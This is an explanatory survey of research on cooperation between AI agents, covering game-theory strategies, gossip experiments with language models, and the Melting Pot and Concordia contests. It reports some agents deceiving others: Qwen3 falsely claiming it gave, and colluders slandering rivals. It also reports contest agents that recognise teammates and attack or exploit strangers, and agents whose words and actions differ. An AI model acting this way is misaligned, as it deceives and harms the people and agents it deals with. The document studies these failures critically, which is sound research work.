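Tit-for-tat performs poorly when players make mistakes. Suppose Alice and Bob both use it, and Alice once defects by mistake. Bob retaliates in the next round, while Alice copies his earlier cooperation. Then Alice retaliates and Bob cooperates. They keep alternating between payoffs of 3 and 0, so each averages 1.5 per round instead of the 2 they would get from mutual cooperation. A second mistake may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. Over a long enough relationship, however rare the mistakes are, the pair averages 1.5 per round, the same as if both chose each move by coin toss.

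Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared three remedies:

- **Generosity** means letting some defections pass. If each player forgives a third of them, a feud ends after two retaliations on average. In a long relationship, a constant defector would then average about 1.67 per round, still less than the 2 from cooperating. If players forgave more than half, defection would pay.
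- **Contrition** means accepting retaliation for one's own mistake without hitting back.
- **Pavlov** is a different strategy, which changes its move whenever the last payoff was low. After Alice's mistake, she keeps defecting because she got 3, and Bob switches to defection because he got 0. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperation.

Researchers found that generous tit-for-tat was highly effective among players that had not adapted to mistakes, while contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation faster among players that had. The right way to forgive therefore also depends on whether the other players have adapted to mistakes.

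### The Bayesian Reciprocator

All these strategies react to moves without asking why the partner made them. They are also written for one game, with one move labelled "cooperate" and another "defect". Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent without either limitation. Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others want and believe from what they do. Their agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, uses it to estimate whether a partner is the same kind of agent, and cares about the partner's payoff to that extent. Player i's utility is

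Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ Rⱼ

where Rᵢ is its own payoff, Rⱼ is the payoff of another player j, and Bᵢⱼ is the probability it assigns to j being a Bayesian Reciprocator too. It works in a loop:

1. Start with Bᵢⱼ at 50%, and divide the rest equally among the other types on a list.
2. Choose the action with the highest utility.
3. When the partner acts, work out how likely each type would have been to act that way, allowing for accidents.
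4. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule, which favours the types that best predicted the action, and repeat.

In a simple game, two players take turns choosing whether to pay 1 to give the other 3 or keep the money. Bob, a Bayesian Reciprocator, gives if 3B is more than 1, where B is the probability he assigns to Alice being one too, so B must be above a third. Alice might instead be selfish, caring only about her own payoff, or altruistic, valuing everyone's payoff equally. Accidents happen 2.5% of the time. If Alice moves first and keeps the money, B falls from 50% to about 5%, and Bob keeps his too. If she gives, B rises to about 66%, and most of the remaining probability is that she is an altruist, who would also have given.

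The same move can mean something else after a different history. Suppose Bob moves first and accidentally keeps. Alice then keeps too, but a reciprocating Alice would also do this because she would take him for selfish. Her refusal is therefore weak evidence against her, and his estimate of her rises to 66%. He gives at his next turn, which brings her estimate of him back to 50%, and she gives again. Each of them misses one gift because of the accident, whereas tit-for-tat would have led to repeated retaliation.

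Bob can reason this way only if he knows what Alice thinks of him, which depends on what she thinks he thinks, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this endless chain by having each agent calculate what an outsider would believe after seeing only what both players saw.

They tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in simulated evolution, where players tend to copy whichever types earn the most. In the first tests, a program generated a new decision every time, with varying numbers of options, costs and recipients. The agent competed against selfish and altruistic players in a population of ten. Bayesian Reciprocators became the most common type when pairs played at least three rounds. With nine rounds, they outcompeted selfish players as long as fewer than about 30% of actions were accidents.

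The second set of tests used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with a population of 100 and rivals that included tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, Pavlov, constant defectors and extortion strategies. Without the Bayesian Reciprocator, cooperation broke down once more than 10% of moves were mistakes, but adding it let cooperation survive two to three times that error rate. It was also the most common strategy in nearly every setting, whether the players moved at the same time or in turn.

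These partners were only partly unknown, since the agent didn't know which type it had met but had every type on its list. The selfish players also chose whatever gave them the highest immediate payoff. A selfish agent that planned ahead could cooperate until its partner trusted it and then defect when the stakes were high. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that a false cooperator would be found out after a few defections, but a single defection may do serious harm if the sum is large.

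Under the formula, the agent values only partners it recognises as its own type, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call it a "parochial cooperator". Once it is sure that a partner is an unconditional altruist, which is a different type, it gives that partner's payoff no weight and stops giving. That may help the strategy spread in a simulation, but it would be troubling in an assistant that serves people, because a company is unlikely to want its kindest customers treated this way.

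### Reputation among strangers

Direct reciprocity needs repeated meetings. Strangers who meet only once can rely on indirect reciprocity, which means helping those who have helped others, if they have information about each other's past. The Bayesian Reciprocator can use this information without modification, since it treats a partner's behavior toward others as more evidence about that partner. In one-off meetings that everyone could observe, it again became the most common type. However, selfish players took over when players misperceived 7.5% or more of the actions.

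In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied whether language-model agents could supply the information themselves through gossip. In their main game, a donor can pay 1 to give a recipient 5. Each then takes the other role with a new partner, and no pair meets twice. Only the recipient sees what the donor did, and then posts a public message about it in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

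Without gossip, nobody else learns of a refusal, so a self-interested donor should always refuse. With gossip, a donor who gives can expect to receive in the next round, give in the one after, and so on. If γ is the weight that an agent puts on a payoff one round later, compared with the same payoff now, this stream is worth

−1 + 5γ − γ² + 5γ³ − … = (5γ − 1)/(1 − γ²)

If a refusal would end all future help, giving is worthwhile when γ is at least the cost divided by the benefit, which is 1/5 here. Cooperation is then an equilibrium, but so is universal refusal. If everyone knows which round is the last, universal refusal is the only equilibrium.

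The proof has a weakness that also matters in practice. In its strategy, recipients report only whether a donor helped, and everyone shuns any donor who has refused. A donor who refuses to help a known defector is therefore reported as a defector too, and would do better to help. Cooperation can still be an equilibrium if agents excuse such refusals, but they then need to know why a donor refused. The proof also shows only that recipients lose nothing by telling the truth, and they gain nothing by it either.

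Zhu and colleagues ran the game with nine agents for 36 rounds, enough for every pair to meet once. They told the agents to maximise their own long-term payoff and set γ at 0.99. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which the donor gave. In the first two columns, the agents believed that the game would continue indefinitely. Zhu and colleagues class the first four models as reasoning models and the rest as chat models.

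| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0 | 94 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 |

Gossip raised cooperation in every model. The reasoning models followed the incentives closely, and with a known last round they almost never gave. When Zhu and colleagues lowered γ to 0.1, below the threshold, DeepSeek's reasoning model stopped giving, though Kimi-K2 still gave about half the time. GPT-4o Mini gave almost regardless of the incentives. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, note that another study found reasoning models free-riding in public goods games. They suggest that better reasoning helps a model act on the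 payoffs it has been told about, whether those reward cooperation or defection. If so, a developer can't count on more capable agents to cooperate where the rules reward defection.

Gossip also worked in a simulated market with six sellers and six buyers, where sellers save money by offering low quality. When buyers could post reviews, sellers run by DeepSeek's reasoning model offered high quality 99% of the time, compared with 11% without reviews. With GPT-4o Mini, reviews barely changed the total payoff.

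Agents also dealt fairly well with liars. In one test, two colluders always refused to give, praised each other and slandered the other agents. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the colluders, because they compared the gossip with their own experience. Self-reports did more damage to cooperation. When donors could post their own account of what they had done, DeepSeek's reasoning model kept cooperating and always told the truth. Qwen3's cooperation fell from 69% to zero, while Kimi-K2's fell to 22% and Llama 4 Maverick's to 15%. Only 36% of Qwen3's reports were honest. In one first round, it refused to give but claimed that it had, because it reasoned that it had no record to lose.

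Cooperation also depended on the form of the messages. It dropped sharply when Zhu and colleagues replaced the text with a 1 or a 0 and didn't tell agents which meant good. This is the same problem as the light in Cat and Dog. Even when they knew what the digits meant, several models did worse than with full messages, which fits the theoretical point that a bare label leaves out the reason for a refusal.

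All of this relied on a permanent public record that every agent read, about partners who couldn't change their names. Real gossip reaches only some people. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites work by Hilbe and colleagues in which well-known reputation rules became unstable when private, noisy observations led agents to hold different opinions of the same individual. An open market of AI agents would need a way to tie records to identities before gossip could serve the same purpose.

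### When cooperators disagree about fairness

Even two agents that both want to cooperate, and trust each other to do so, can fail if they have different ideas of a fair deal. Game theorists illustrate this with two people who want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. In this version, from Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, the players' gains are unequal:

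| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Nobody gains by defecting here, since a mismatch gives both players nothing. But there are at least three reasonable ways to choose a concert. The players could maximise their total payoff by choosing Bach, which gives 5 rather than 4. If they care most about whoever gets less, Stravinsky is better because the lowest payoff is 2 instead of 1. A third principle, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, is to maximise the product of the two payoffs. The players can do this by tossing a coin they can both see to choose the concert. Their average payoffs are then 3 and 1.5, a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert alone.

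If the row player's developer chose the first principle and the column player's developer chose the second, their agents would go to different concerts every night. This failure doesn't require selfishness, since the agents would do just as badly if each held the principle that favours the other. If the payoffs were symmetric, with 3 and 2 at one concert and 2 and 3 at the other, any impartial principle would recommend the coin toss. But disagreement becomes likely when the parties' positions differ, as they usually do in trade or climate talks.

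Stastny and colleagues trained agents independently of one another, using two methods designed to produce cooperation. One extends tit-for-tat to more complicated games. The developer picks a principle of fairness, and the agent learns to act on it and to punish partners who depart from it. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation has one obvious meaning, the agents usually cooperated. In bargaining games with unequal gains, agents did slightly worse even when they shared a principle, and much worse when they didn't.

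In one of these games, two players move around a grid and collect coins. Some coins need both players to collect them and benefit one player more. Others can be taken by one player alone. An agent trained to avoid inequality expects the worse-off player to take some of the coins that need only one player. An agent that maximises the players' total reward treats this as defection and punishes it, so their disagreement about fairness leads to continuing conflict.

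As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose giving each agent a set of acceptable principles. When the partner departs from the agent's current principle, the agent checks whether another principle in its set would explain the behaviour. If so, it picks again from the set. It punishes only behaviour that no principle in the set explains. In the concert game, if both agents accepted the first two principles and chose at random after every mismatch, they would miss each other once on average before settling on a concert. Coordination failed only when the two sets had no principle in common.

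In the coin game, the maximum score is 1, for an outcome that is ideal under some principle. One pair of agents with different fixed principles scored 0.12. Making one of them flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making the other flexible instead raised it to 0.91.

Flexibility has a price, because a stubborn partner can exploit it. An agent that accepts either concert will end up at whichever one its partner insists on. If we ignore the few rounds lost to mismatches, the developers of the two agents face this choice:

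| | Flexible | Stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| **Flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Stubborn** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A stubborn agent insists on its own favourite concert, which makes this a game of Chicken where stubbornness plays the role of daring. When agents can adapt to different norms, the bargaining problem shifts from which concert to attend to how the agents are designed.

Stastny and colleagues argue that no agent design can remove this trade-off, even if the agents can talk. Suppose each agent's strategy belongs to an equilibrium that leads to its own favourite concert. When the two meet, the row player can't get more than 2. If it could, it would have a reason to deviate from the column player's equilibrium, so that would not be an equilibrium. For the same reason, the column player can't get more than 1. An agent can do better with partners who hold other principles only by making concessions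 that some partner could exploit.

The remedy also requires developers to list the principles beforehand, and agents to know each other's payoffs so that they can tell a different idea of fairness from greed. An agent does not know a stranger's payoffs, so the stranger could exaggerate what it stands to lose and present a selfish demand as a fair one.

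## Testing agents on populations they have not met

Players in the Hanabi and Overcooked cross-play tests shared a reward, so none could gain by taking advantage of another. In a mixed-motive game, an unknown partner might be a reciprocator, a free rider or someone who cooperates with everybody, and an agent has to find out which.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a large set of tests of how agents handle unfamiliar populations. Building a new test environment takes about as much work as making a new computer game, but a tester can also create a new test by changing the other players in an existing environment, because they are part of what an agent has to cope with. Each Melting Pot scenario combines an environment the agents know from training with a background population they have never met.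 Developers can train the agents under evaluation, called the focal population, in the environment without restriction, but never with the background agents.

### One fleet among other cars

To explain what they want to measure, Leibo and colleagues give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival vehicles or make up most of the traffic. The share could change overnight if a competitor recalled its cars. The fleet has to work in all of these cases.

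Melting Pot varies the mix of focal agents, which are being tested, and background agents, which they have not met. In visitor mode, background agents outnumber focal agents, so the focal agents have to fit in with the background agents' habits. In resident mode, focal agents are the majority and have to keep cooperating with each other despite a few strangers. Some scenarios split the places evenly. In universalisation mode, the tester draws one focal agent and fills every place with copies of it, to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

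In one farming game, the right behaviour depends on the mode. Sixteen players plant and eat berries, which ripen faster when more of them are the same colour. The focal agents prefer red. In the resident scenario, a single visitor keeps replanting berries in green, and the focal agents should stop it with a beam that temporarily freezes other players. In the visitor scenario, four focal agents join twelve players that keep planting green. Here the focal agents should give up on red, because planting it slows the harvest for everyone.

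The main score is the focal per-capita return:

score = (1/m) Σᵢ cᵢ E[Rᵢ]

The sum runs over all players. Rᵢ is the total reward of player i in one episode, cᵢ is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a background player, and m is the number of focal players. E is the average over the agents the tester might draw from the two populations. If two focal players earn 30 and 20 in a game with six background players, the score is 25, whatever the background players earn.

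The tester draws each focal agent independently, so a developer can't submit a team with fixed roles. Universalisation mode, in which an agent plays with copies of itself, reveals when a population depends on such roles. In a chemistry game where players must keep two cycles of reactions running, agents trained with one algorithm averaged 237.9 with their training partners and 1.5 with copies of themselves. Each had apparently learned one part of the work and relied on others to do the rest.

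To make the background agents, a designer decides how they should behave and then rewards them for specific events during training, such as picking up a certain item. Short programs can combine the resulting habits, as in a bot that cleans a river only while others are cleaning it too. Leibo and colleagues also built partners for a skill that no agent had yet learned. In one game, two players have to trust each other to guard the two entrances of a room full of apples and not to eat too many. The designers penalised the bots for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room, so each bot stayed on its side, guarded its entrance and left the other half of the apples alone, as a trustworthy partner would.

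### Prosocial agents among strangers

Leibo and colleagues ran about 85 scenarios in 21 environments. They used three algorithms that learn by trial and error from rewards (A3C, V-MPO and OPRE) and trained every agent for a billion steps. Each algorithm had a selfish variant, which learned from its own reward, and a prosocial variant, which learned from the group's average reward. They did not use the prosocial variant in games of pure conflict, where that average is always zero.

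The prosocial agents did worse overall. The table gives average returns for the A3C agents in three of the social dilemmas.

| Game | Players present | Selfish | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Training partners only | 7.1 | 20.0 |
| | 1 focal agent, 7 cooperators | 30.9 | 5.7 |
| | 1 focal agent, 7 unforgiving reciprocators | 32.9 | 9.1 |
| | 6 focal agents, 2 defectors | 7.4 | 6.3 |
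| Shared orchard | Training partners only | 16.1 | 51.2 |
| | 14 focal agents, 2 over-harvesters | 16.1 | 16.4 |
| | 10 focal agents, 6 over-harvesters | 16.7 | 5.5 |
| Clean Up | Training partners only | 0.0 | 36.9 |
| | 4 focal agents, 3 free riders | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| | 6 focal agents, 1 reciprocator | 35.7 | 144.9 |

Leibo and colleagues argue that defectors could exploit the prosocial agents because those agents had learned only to cooperate, having trained only with others who shared their rewards. The orchard results fit this explanation well. Apples there stop growing back if players strip a patch bare. Among themselves, the prosocial agents held back and earned three times as much as the selfish ones. With two greedy strangers present, they lost nearly all of this advantage, and with six, they earned a third as much as the selfish agents.

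The prisoner's dilemma fits less well. In this version, eight players gather tokens for cooperation or defection and then confront each other. Mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while its partner gets nothing. The prosocial agents scored only about a point less than the selfish agents against defectors, but far less among cooperators, where nobody was trying to exploit them.

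An agent that declines to exploit a cooperator gives up only one point per encounter, which can't explain a fivefold gap. Part of the gap comes from a rule that whoever earns less in an encounter must leave for a fifth of the episode, which lets a defector among cooperators go straight from one victim to the next. But under the same rules, the prosocial agents averaged 20 with their training partners and earned less than 6 among strangers who also cooperated. They had probably come to depend on their partners' particular habits as well as their goodwill.

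The results of the farming game support the same conclusion. The twelve residents who planted green were following a different convention, and the prosocial visitors averaged 14 to 39 among them, compared with 126 to 140 for the selfish visitors. Prosocial training also makes learning harder, because an agent that receives the group's average reward is rewarded when others do the work, so it can't easily tell which of its own actions helped.

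In Clean Up, seven players eat apples that grow only while somebody keeps a nearby river clean, and cleaning earns no reward. Agents trained to be selfish never learned to clean, so they had no apples when they played among themselves. Leibo and colleagues report that only prosocial agents did significantly better than chance. They conclude that a good agent will need to balance selfishness and prosociality according to the situation.

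*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 environments and 250 scenarios, and allowed players to have different roles. It also changed the training setup. Prosocial agents again did worse overall, but this time they did best in the prisoner's dilemma, as well as in Clean Up and the open orchard. A3C, slightly modified and renamed, rose from last to first among the three algorithms. Prosocial training is therefore risky among strangers, but how risky it is in a particular game depends on training details that have little to do with social behaviour.

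### Rewards that the score leaves out

In the formula, cᵢ is 0 for every background player, so harm to strangers doesn't lower the score. Suppose a visitor meets a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma above. If the visitor cooperates, both get 3. If it defects, it gets 4 and the stranger gets nothing, so the visitor's score rises while the pair's total falls from 6 to 4. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge this in their notes on the scenarios. They write that a rational visitor's objective among unconditional cooperators is to exploit them, and that the right choice among altruists who spend their time cleaning the river is to eat the apples.

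They chose this score to get a single clear measure for comparing algorithms. Agapiou and colleagues add that the combined reward of all players wouldn't work for the whole suite, because it is always zero in games of pure conflict. Both papers suggest measuring the background population's return separately, as a possible sign of how the agents would affect people.

When Leibo and colleagues did this, the prosocial agents looked much better. Background players earned more on average with them than with selfish agents. The exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, where the prosocial agents had failed to learn their share of the work. In Chicken, prosocial agents greatly raised the background players' returns but made them slightly less equal, probably because only some background players found a prosocial agent to exploit. These figures cover only scenarios in which focal agents weren't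 the majority, so they don't show how a small group of background players would fare among mostly prosocial agents.

A developer who looked only at the main score would therefore tend to choose the selfish agents, but a person who had to share a road with the chosen agents might prefer the prosocial ones.

The scores also need careful interpretation because they are relative. To make games comparable, the researchers rescaled each result so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is often an agent that acts at random, and the best is often one that trained on the test scenario itself. In a coin-collecting game in *Melting Pot 2.0*, the random agent did so badly that all the others seemed successful, although none had learned to cooperate. In one kitchen scenario, the random agent beat every trained agent because the resident cooks were competent and it stayed out of their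 way.

### A contest won by recognising teammates

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 public contest in which people competed for this score. The organisers defined cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals "in ways that also promote social welfare" across many environments and partners. But they ranked the entries by focal per-capita return, which they expected to be a good enough measure, and used only scenarios in which an agent could reach its goals while also benefiting the group.

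More than 600 people took part in the contest. They could train agents in four environments: the prisoner's dilemma, Clean Up, the farming game, and Territory, in which nine players start in separate rooms and earn rewards by claiming walls. During development, teams could practise on 22 public scenarios. For ten days they could also see their scores on 12 of the 51 hidden scenarios, though not the scenarios themselves. In the final evaluation, 23 teams were tested on all 51 hidden scenarios, and eight beat the best earlier method.

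The winning team didn't train its agents. It wrote separate rules for each game by hand and revised them after watching what went wrong. In Territory, each agent begins with a fixed sequence of turns and shots from the beam that claims walls. If a neighbour doesn't perform the same sequence, the agent treats it as a stranger. It then tracks when strangers have just fired, since they can't fire again immediately, and tries to shoot them. Players eliminated this way never return to the game. In one video from the contest, two focal agents eliminate the only background agent nearby and then share the territory peacefully.

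This works like the handshake in Bandyopadhyay and colleagues' socially intelligent population, except that when a newcomer gets the signal wrong, its partner attacks instead of adapting.

Other leading teams had similar ideas. One had its agents paint their walls in a set pattern so that they could recognise each other before invading their neighbours. Another thought the ideal strategy in the prisoner's dilemma was to cooperate with its own agents and defect against everyone else, but it couldn't tell them apart, so it settled for cooperating with everyone. In Clean Up, some agents lined up at an agreed spot to count their teammates. They then cleaned until a stranger who reciprocates joined in, and left to eat apples while the stranger kept cleaning.

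Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high scores often left the background population badly off, especially if they used handwritten rules. The two highest-ranked teams placed there because of a few games and did very poorly in others. The organisers concluded that they should have ranked teams separately for each environment, made the hidden scenarios less like the public ones, and used several measures of social welfare.

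The car company's fleet could pass both the resident and the universalisation tests if its cars recognised each other and treated all other vehicles as obstacles, even if none of them had learned to cooperate with a stranger.

### Concordia

Many of the same organisers ran the next contest in 2024, this time for agents based on language models. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues published the results in December 2025 as *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Concordia is a text-based simulator that the Cooperative AI Foundation compares to a tabletop role-playing game. Agents describe in ordinary language what they want to do, and another language model, the game master, determines what happens. Each agent receives a character whose memories and place in society its developer can't know in advance.

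| Environment | Situation |
|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk and then play small games such as Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma |
| Pub Coordination | Friends with different favourites choose a pub, and one may turn out to be closed |
| Haggling | Fruit merchants bargain over prices for several rounds |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike. Enough strikers win better wages for all, but those who keep working still get paid |
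| State Formation | The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to win over their own people |

The organisers tried to close a loophole that contestants had exploited a year earlier. The 2023 scenarios only had to let an agent do well while benefiting others. The new ones were supposed to be "cooperation-eliciting", meaning that an agent would do well if and only if it found and used opportunities for mutual gain. For each environment, the designers classified strategies in advance as cooperative or uncooperative. In Smith and colleagues' formal protocol, an agent's score depends on the proportion of all players, including strangers, who play cooperative strategies together.

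In the contest, a language model awarded each agent points for the outcomes the game master produced. The organisers treated an agent's own points as a measure of its cooperation, reasoning that selfish moves usually lost it more points than they gained. Scoring agents by their own points matches scoring them by cooperation only to the extent that the designers succeeded in making cooperation earn more points than selfishness.

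The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. The teams wrote only the code around the language model, which determines what information to store, how to prompt the model and how to use its output. All agents ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that teams couldn't win by paying for a better one. Smith and colleagues chose it for its performance at a low price. It dates from 2024, about two years before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and was a small model even then. The agents sometimes failed to give a relevant answer. The contest's scores therefore show what people could do with a weak model, and can't be used to estimate how well agents would do with current ones.

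### An unstable ranking

The final evaluation used 14 hidden scenarios in the same five environments, with new places, times and numbers of players. Background characters behaved in ways people often do. Some were naive altruists, some were stubborn, and some cooperated only if others did. As in Melting Pot, an agent sometimes joined a group of strangers and sometimes belonged to the majority.

On a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score in a scenario) to 1 (the highest), agents averaged 0.426. Their average was close to 0.9 in one scenario and above 0.5 in several others, but below 0.5 in most. Only five of the 25 entries clearly beat a simple baseline called the rational agent, and most did about as well as the baseline or worse.

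The organisers ranked all the agents with Elo ratings, as in chess. The five best then played each other and the baseline in a cross-play round. Here are their ratings in both stages.

| Agent | First stage | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |
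| megamind | 1588 | 1433 |

The leader of the first stage, megamind, came last in cross-play, behind the baseline, though three other ways of combining the results put it fourth of six. The overall winner, cgcal, had been fourth in the first stage by Elo, but other methods placed it anywhere from second to thirteenth. The first-stage ratings were also close together. Megamind led cgcal by 24 points, so on the usual Elo scale it would be expected to beat cgcal about 53% of the time.

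The strangers in the first stage were background characters written by the organisers, while those in cross-play came from other teams, who also wanted to win. An agent that handles one kind of stranger well may not handle the other. However, with only six agents and such small differences, some of the change between stages could be chance.

The agents' designs may partly explain their results. The winning agent looked for common ground between the other characters while considering its own expected profit. The runner-up first built a model of the situation and the people in it, then asked for advice based on game theory. The third-place agent scored each possible action from 0 to 10 for how much it might lose and chose the safest. Megamind picked whichever of its personalities seemed best for countering its current opponents, an approach that may depend on facing familiar kinds of opponents.

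Some teams again tried to recognise their own agents. One entry included a detector for copies of itself, and another looked for colluders and changed its strategy when it found them. These entries finished 20th and 23rd of 26 in the first stage, counting the baseline. Recognising teammates evidently helped much less here than in Territory, perhaps because Gemma was bad at it or because there was less to gain from turning on strangers.

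### Persuasion and norm enforcement

Before the contest began, Smith and colleagues labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it would require. They then estimated how much the need for each skill lowered the average agent's expected score. The drop was 10 to 20 percentage points for each of persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their ability to persuade. The lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, which means recognising when someone isn't cooperating and responding with a suitable sanction.

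The strike needs both skills. A worker who only cooperates will walk out alone and lose a day's pay. To succeed, the worker has to convince enough colleagues to join and give them a reason not to return to work while others are still striking. In the terms of the previous section, the agent has to be a reciprocator and also raise the share of reciprocators around it.

The evidence for these particular weaknesses is less strong than the percentages suggest, because the skill labels largely depend on the environment. For example, every environment except Haggling is labelled for persuasion, and only Reality Show is labelled for following conventions. With five environments, it is hard to separate the effect of a skill from everything else that makes a bargaining scene easier than a strike.

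Transcripts and a survey of the teams suggest simpler causes for some of the failures. Agents lost track of their goals, made selfish choices, or said one thing and did another. Such inconsistency is especially damaging among strangers, who at first can judge an agent only by its words.

Smith and colleagues also had a language model describe and rate the agents' behaviour, but its judgments are a weak guide to skill. In one transcript, a merchant called Maeve says she paid two coins for each of her bruised apples, offers them for one and a half, then lowers the price to one and a quarter. The model's summary describes her as flexible and the deal she reached as pragmatic, but she sold at a loss if she was telling the truth about what she paid. Another summary describes a merchant as having strong interpersonal skills, although she never closed a deal.

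### Strangers by design

In both Melting Pot and Concordia, the strangers are mostly familiar types that the designers thought of, such as altruists, free riders and reciprocators, and a developer who knows this can prepare for them. Even so, several Concordia teams reported that their agents did much better in the practice scenarios than in the final ones, though the environments were the same. A population of real strangers would be even less familiar than the one in the final scenarios.

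The designers also finished the background agents before they knew which focal agents would face them, so no background agent could search for a particular focal agent's weaknesses. A dishonest trader who met the same shopping assistant every day would have the time and motive to do so. Concordia's cross-play round is closer to real conditions because rival teams wrote the partners. But these partners all ran on the same model, whereas agents in an open market would run on many different models.

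Contestants had been told that cooperation would be rewarded, so an agent that assumed cooperation was the right response would usually have been correct without judging the situation. Smith and colleagues added some uncooperative populations to the final evaluation to see whether agents would notice, but most of the scenarios still rewarded cooperation. An agent that meets strangers outside a contest has no assurance that cooperation will be rewarded, so it has to decide whether there is anything to gain from working together before it can decide how.

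Someone also has to define what counts as cooperation. In the labour scenario, the workers cooperate by striking. Scoring this as a success means counting the workers' gains and leaving out the boss's losses, a choice many people would accept. But the same scoring rule would give full marks to colluding petrol stations, and measuring the background population's return wouldn't reveal the harm to motorists unless the designers had included them in the simulation.

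## How current language models treat unfamiliar partners

An agent that always cooperates and an agent that reciprocates behave identically as long as their partner cooperates, so a test that only counts cooperative moves gives both a perfect score. But a defector could exploit the first agent forever and the second only briefly. To tell the two apart, a tester has to change the partner and see whether the agent's behavior changes.

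The Concordia contest used a small model from 2024, but several 2026 studies tested newer models from many developers, mostly in much simpler games.

### How much models cooperate

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 short stories about high-stakes choices. GPT-5.1 wrote the stories from a catalogue of AI risks and gave each the structure of a standard game from game theory. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate.

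Each model played both sides of every story without communicating. It succeeded if the two choices produced the highest combined payoff. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Game | Difficulty | All 15 models | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each side gains by defecting | 47 | 98 | 59 | 9 |
| Chicken | Each side wants the other to yield | 77 | 92 | 91 | 79 |
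| Concert game | The sides prefer different ways to coordinate | 47 | 68 | 40 | 57 |
| Stag hunt | The best outcome is risky unless both sides try for it | 57 | 70 | 31 | 31 |
| Coordination | The sides only have to match | 80 | 91 | 81 | 92 |
| All scenarios | | 61 | 87 | 63 | 46 |

On average, the models did no better than chance in the concert game, since two people tossing coins would match half the time. EuroSafeAI's *Multi-Agent AI Safety*, a web page from the research group behind the benchmark, still lists results from an earlier set of 2,009 scenarios. Those results were similar, at 62% overall and 44% in prisoner's dilemmas.

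Each story lasts for one move, so the model has no behaviour to respond to, and its score shows what it does by default with a party it knows nothing about. Each model also plays both sides, which raises the scores of cooperative models because they always meet an equally cooperative partner. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the average success rate fell by six points, and the most cooperative models accounted for most of the drop.

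*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in repeated games, against each other and against scripted strategies such as tit-for-tat, and found an even wider spread. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play the game once. The models differed far less in pure coordination games. A model's developer was a better predictor of how much it cooperated than its size, reasoning ability or generation.

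Cooperation also changed between versions. Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% in Gemini 3, while OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so the decline doesn't extend to all of OpenAI's models. Affonso warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would see 33 times as many defections, but this is a mistake, since defections would rise from about 50% to 94%. Still, a software update could change a trading partner's behavior so much that past dealings no longer predict it.

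### When the partner changes

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that newer models respond to a partner. The models played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against one of two scripted partners. The generous partner rewarded cooperation and often overlooked defection. The extortionate partner cooperated just enough to keep the model cooperating while earning more itself. The researchers also told the model about the partner's reputation and showed it a picture of the partner's facial expression after each round.

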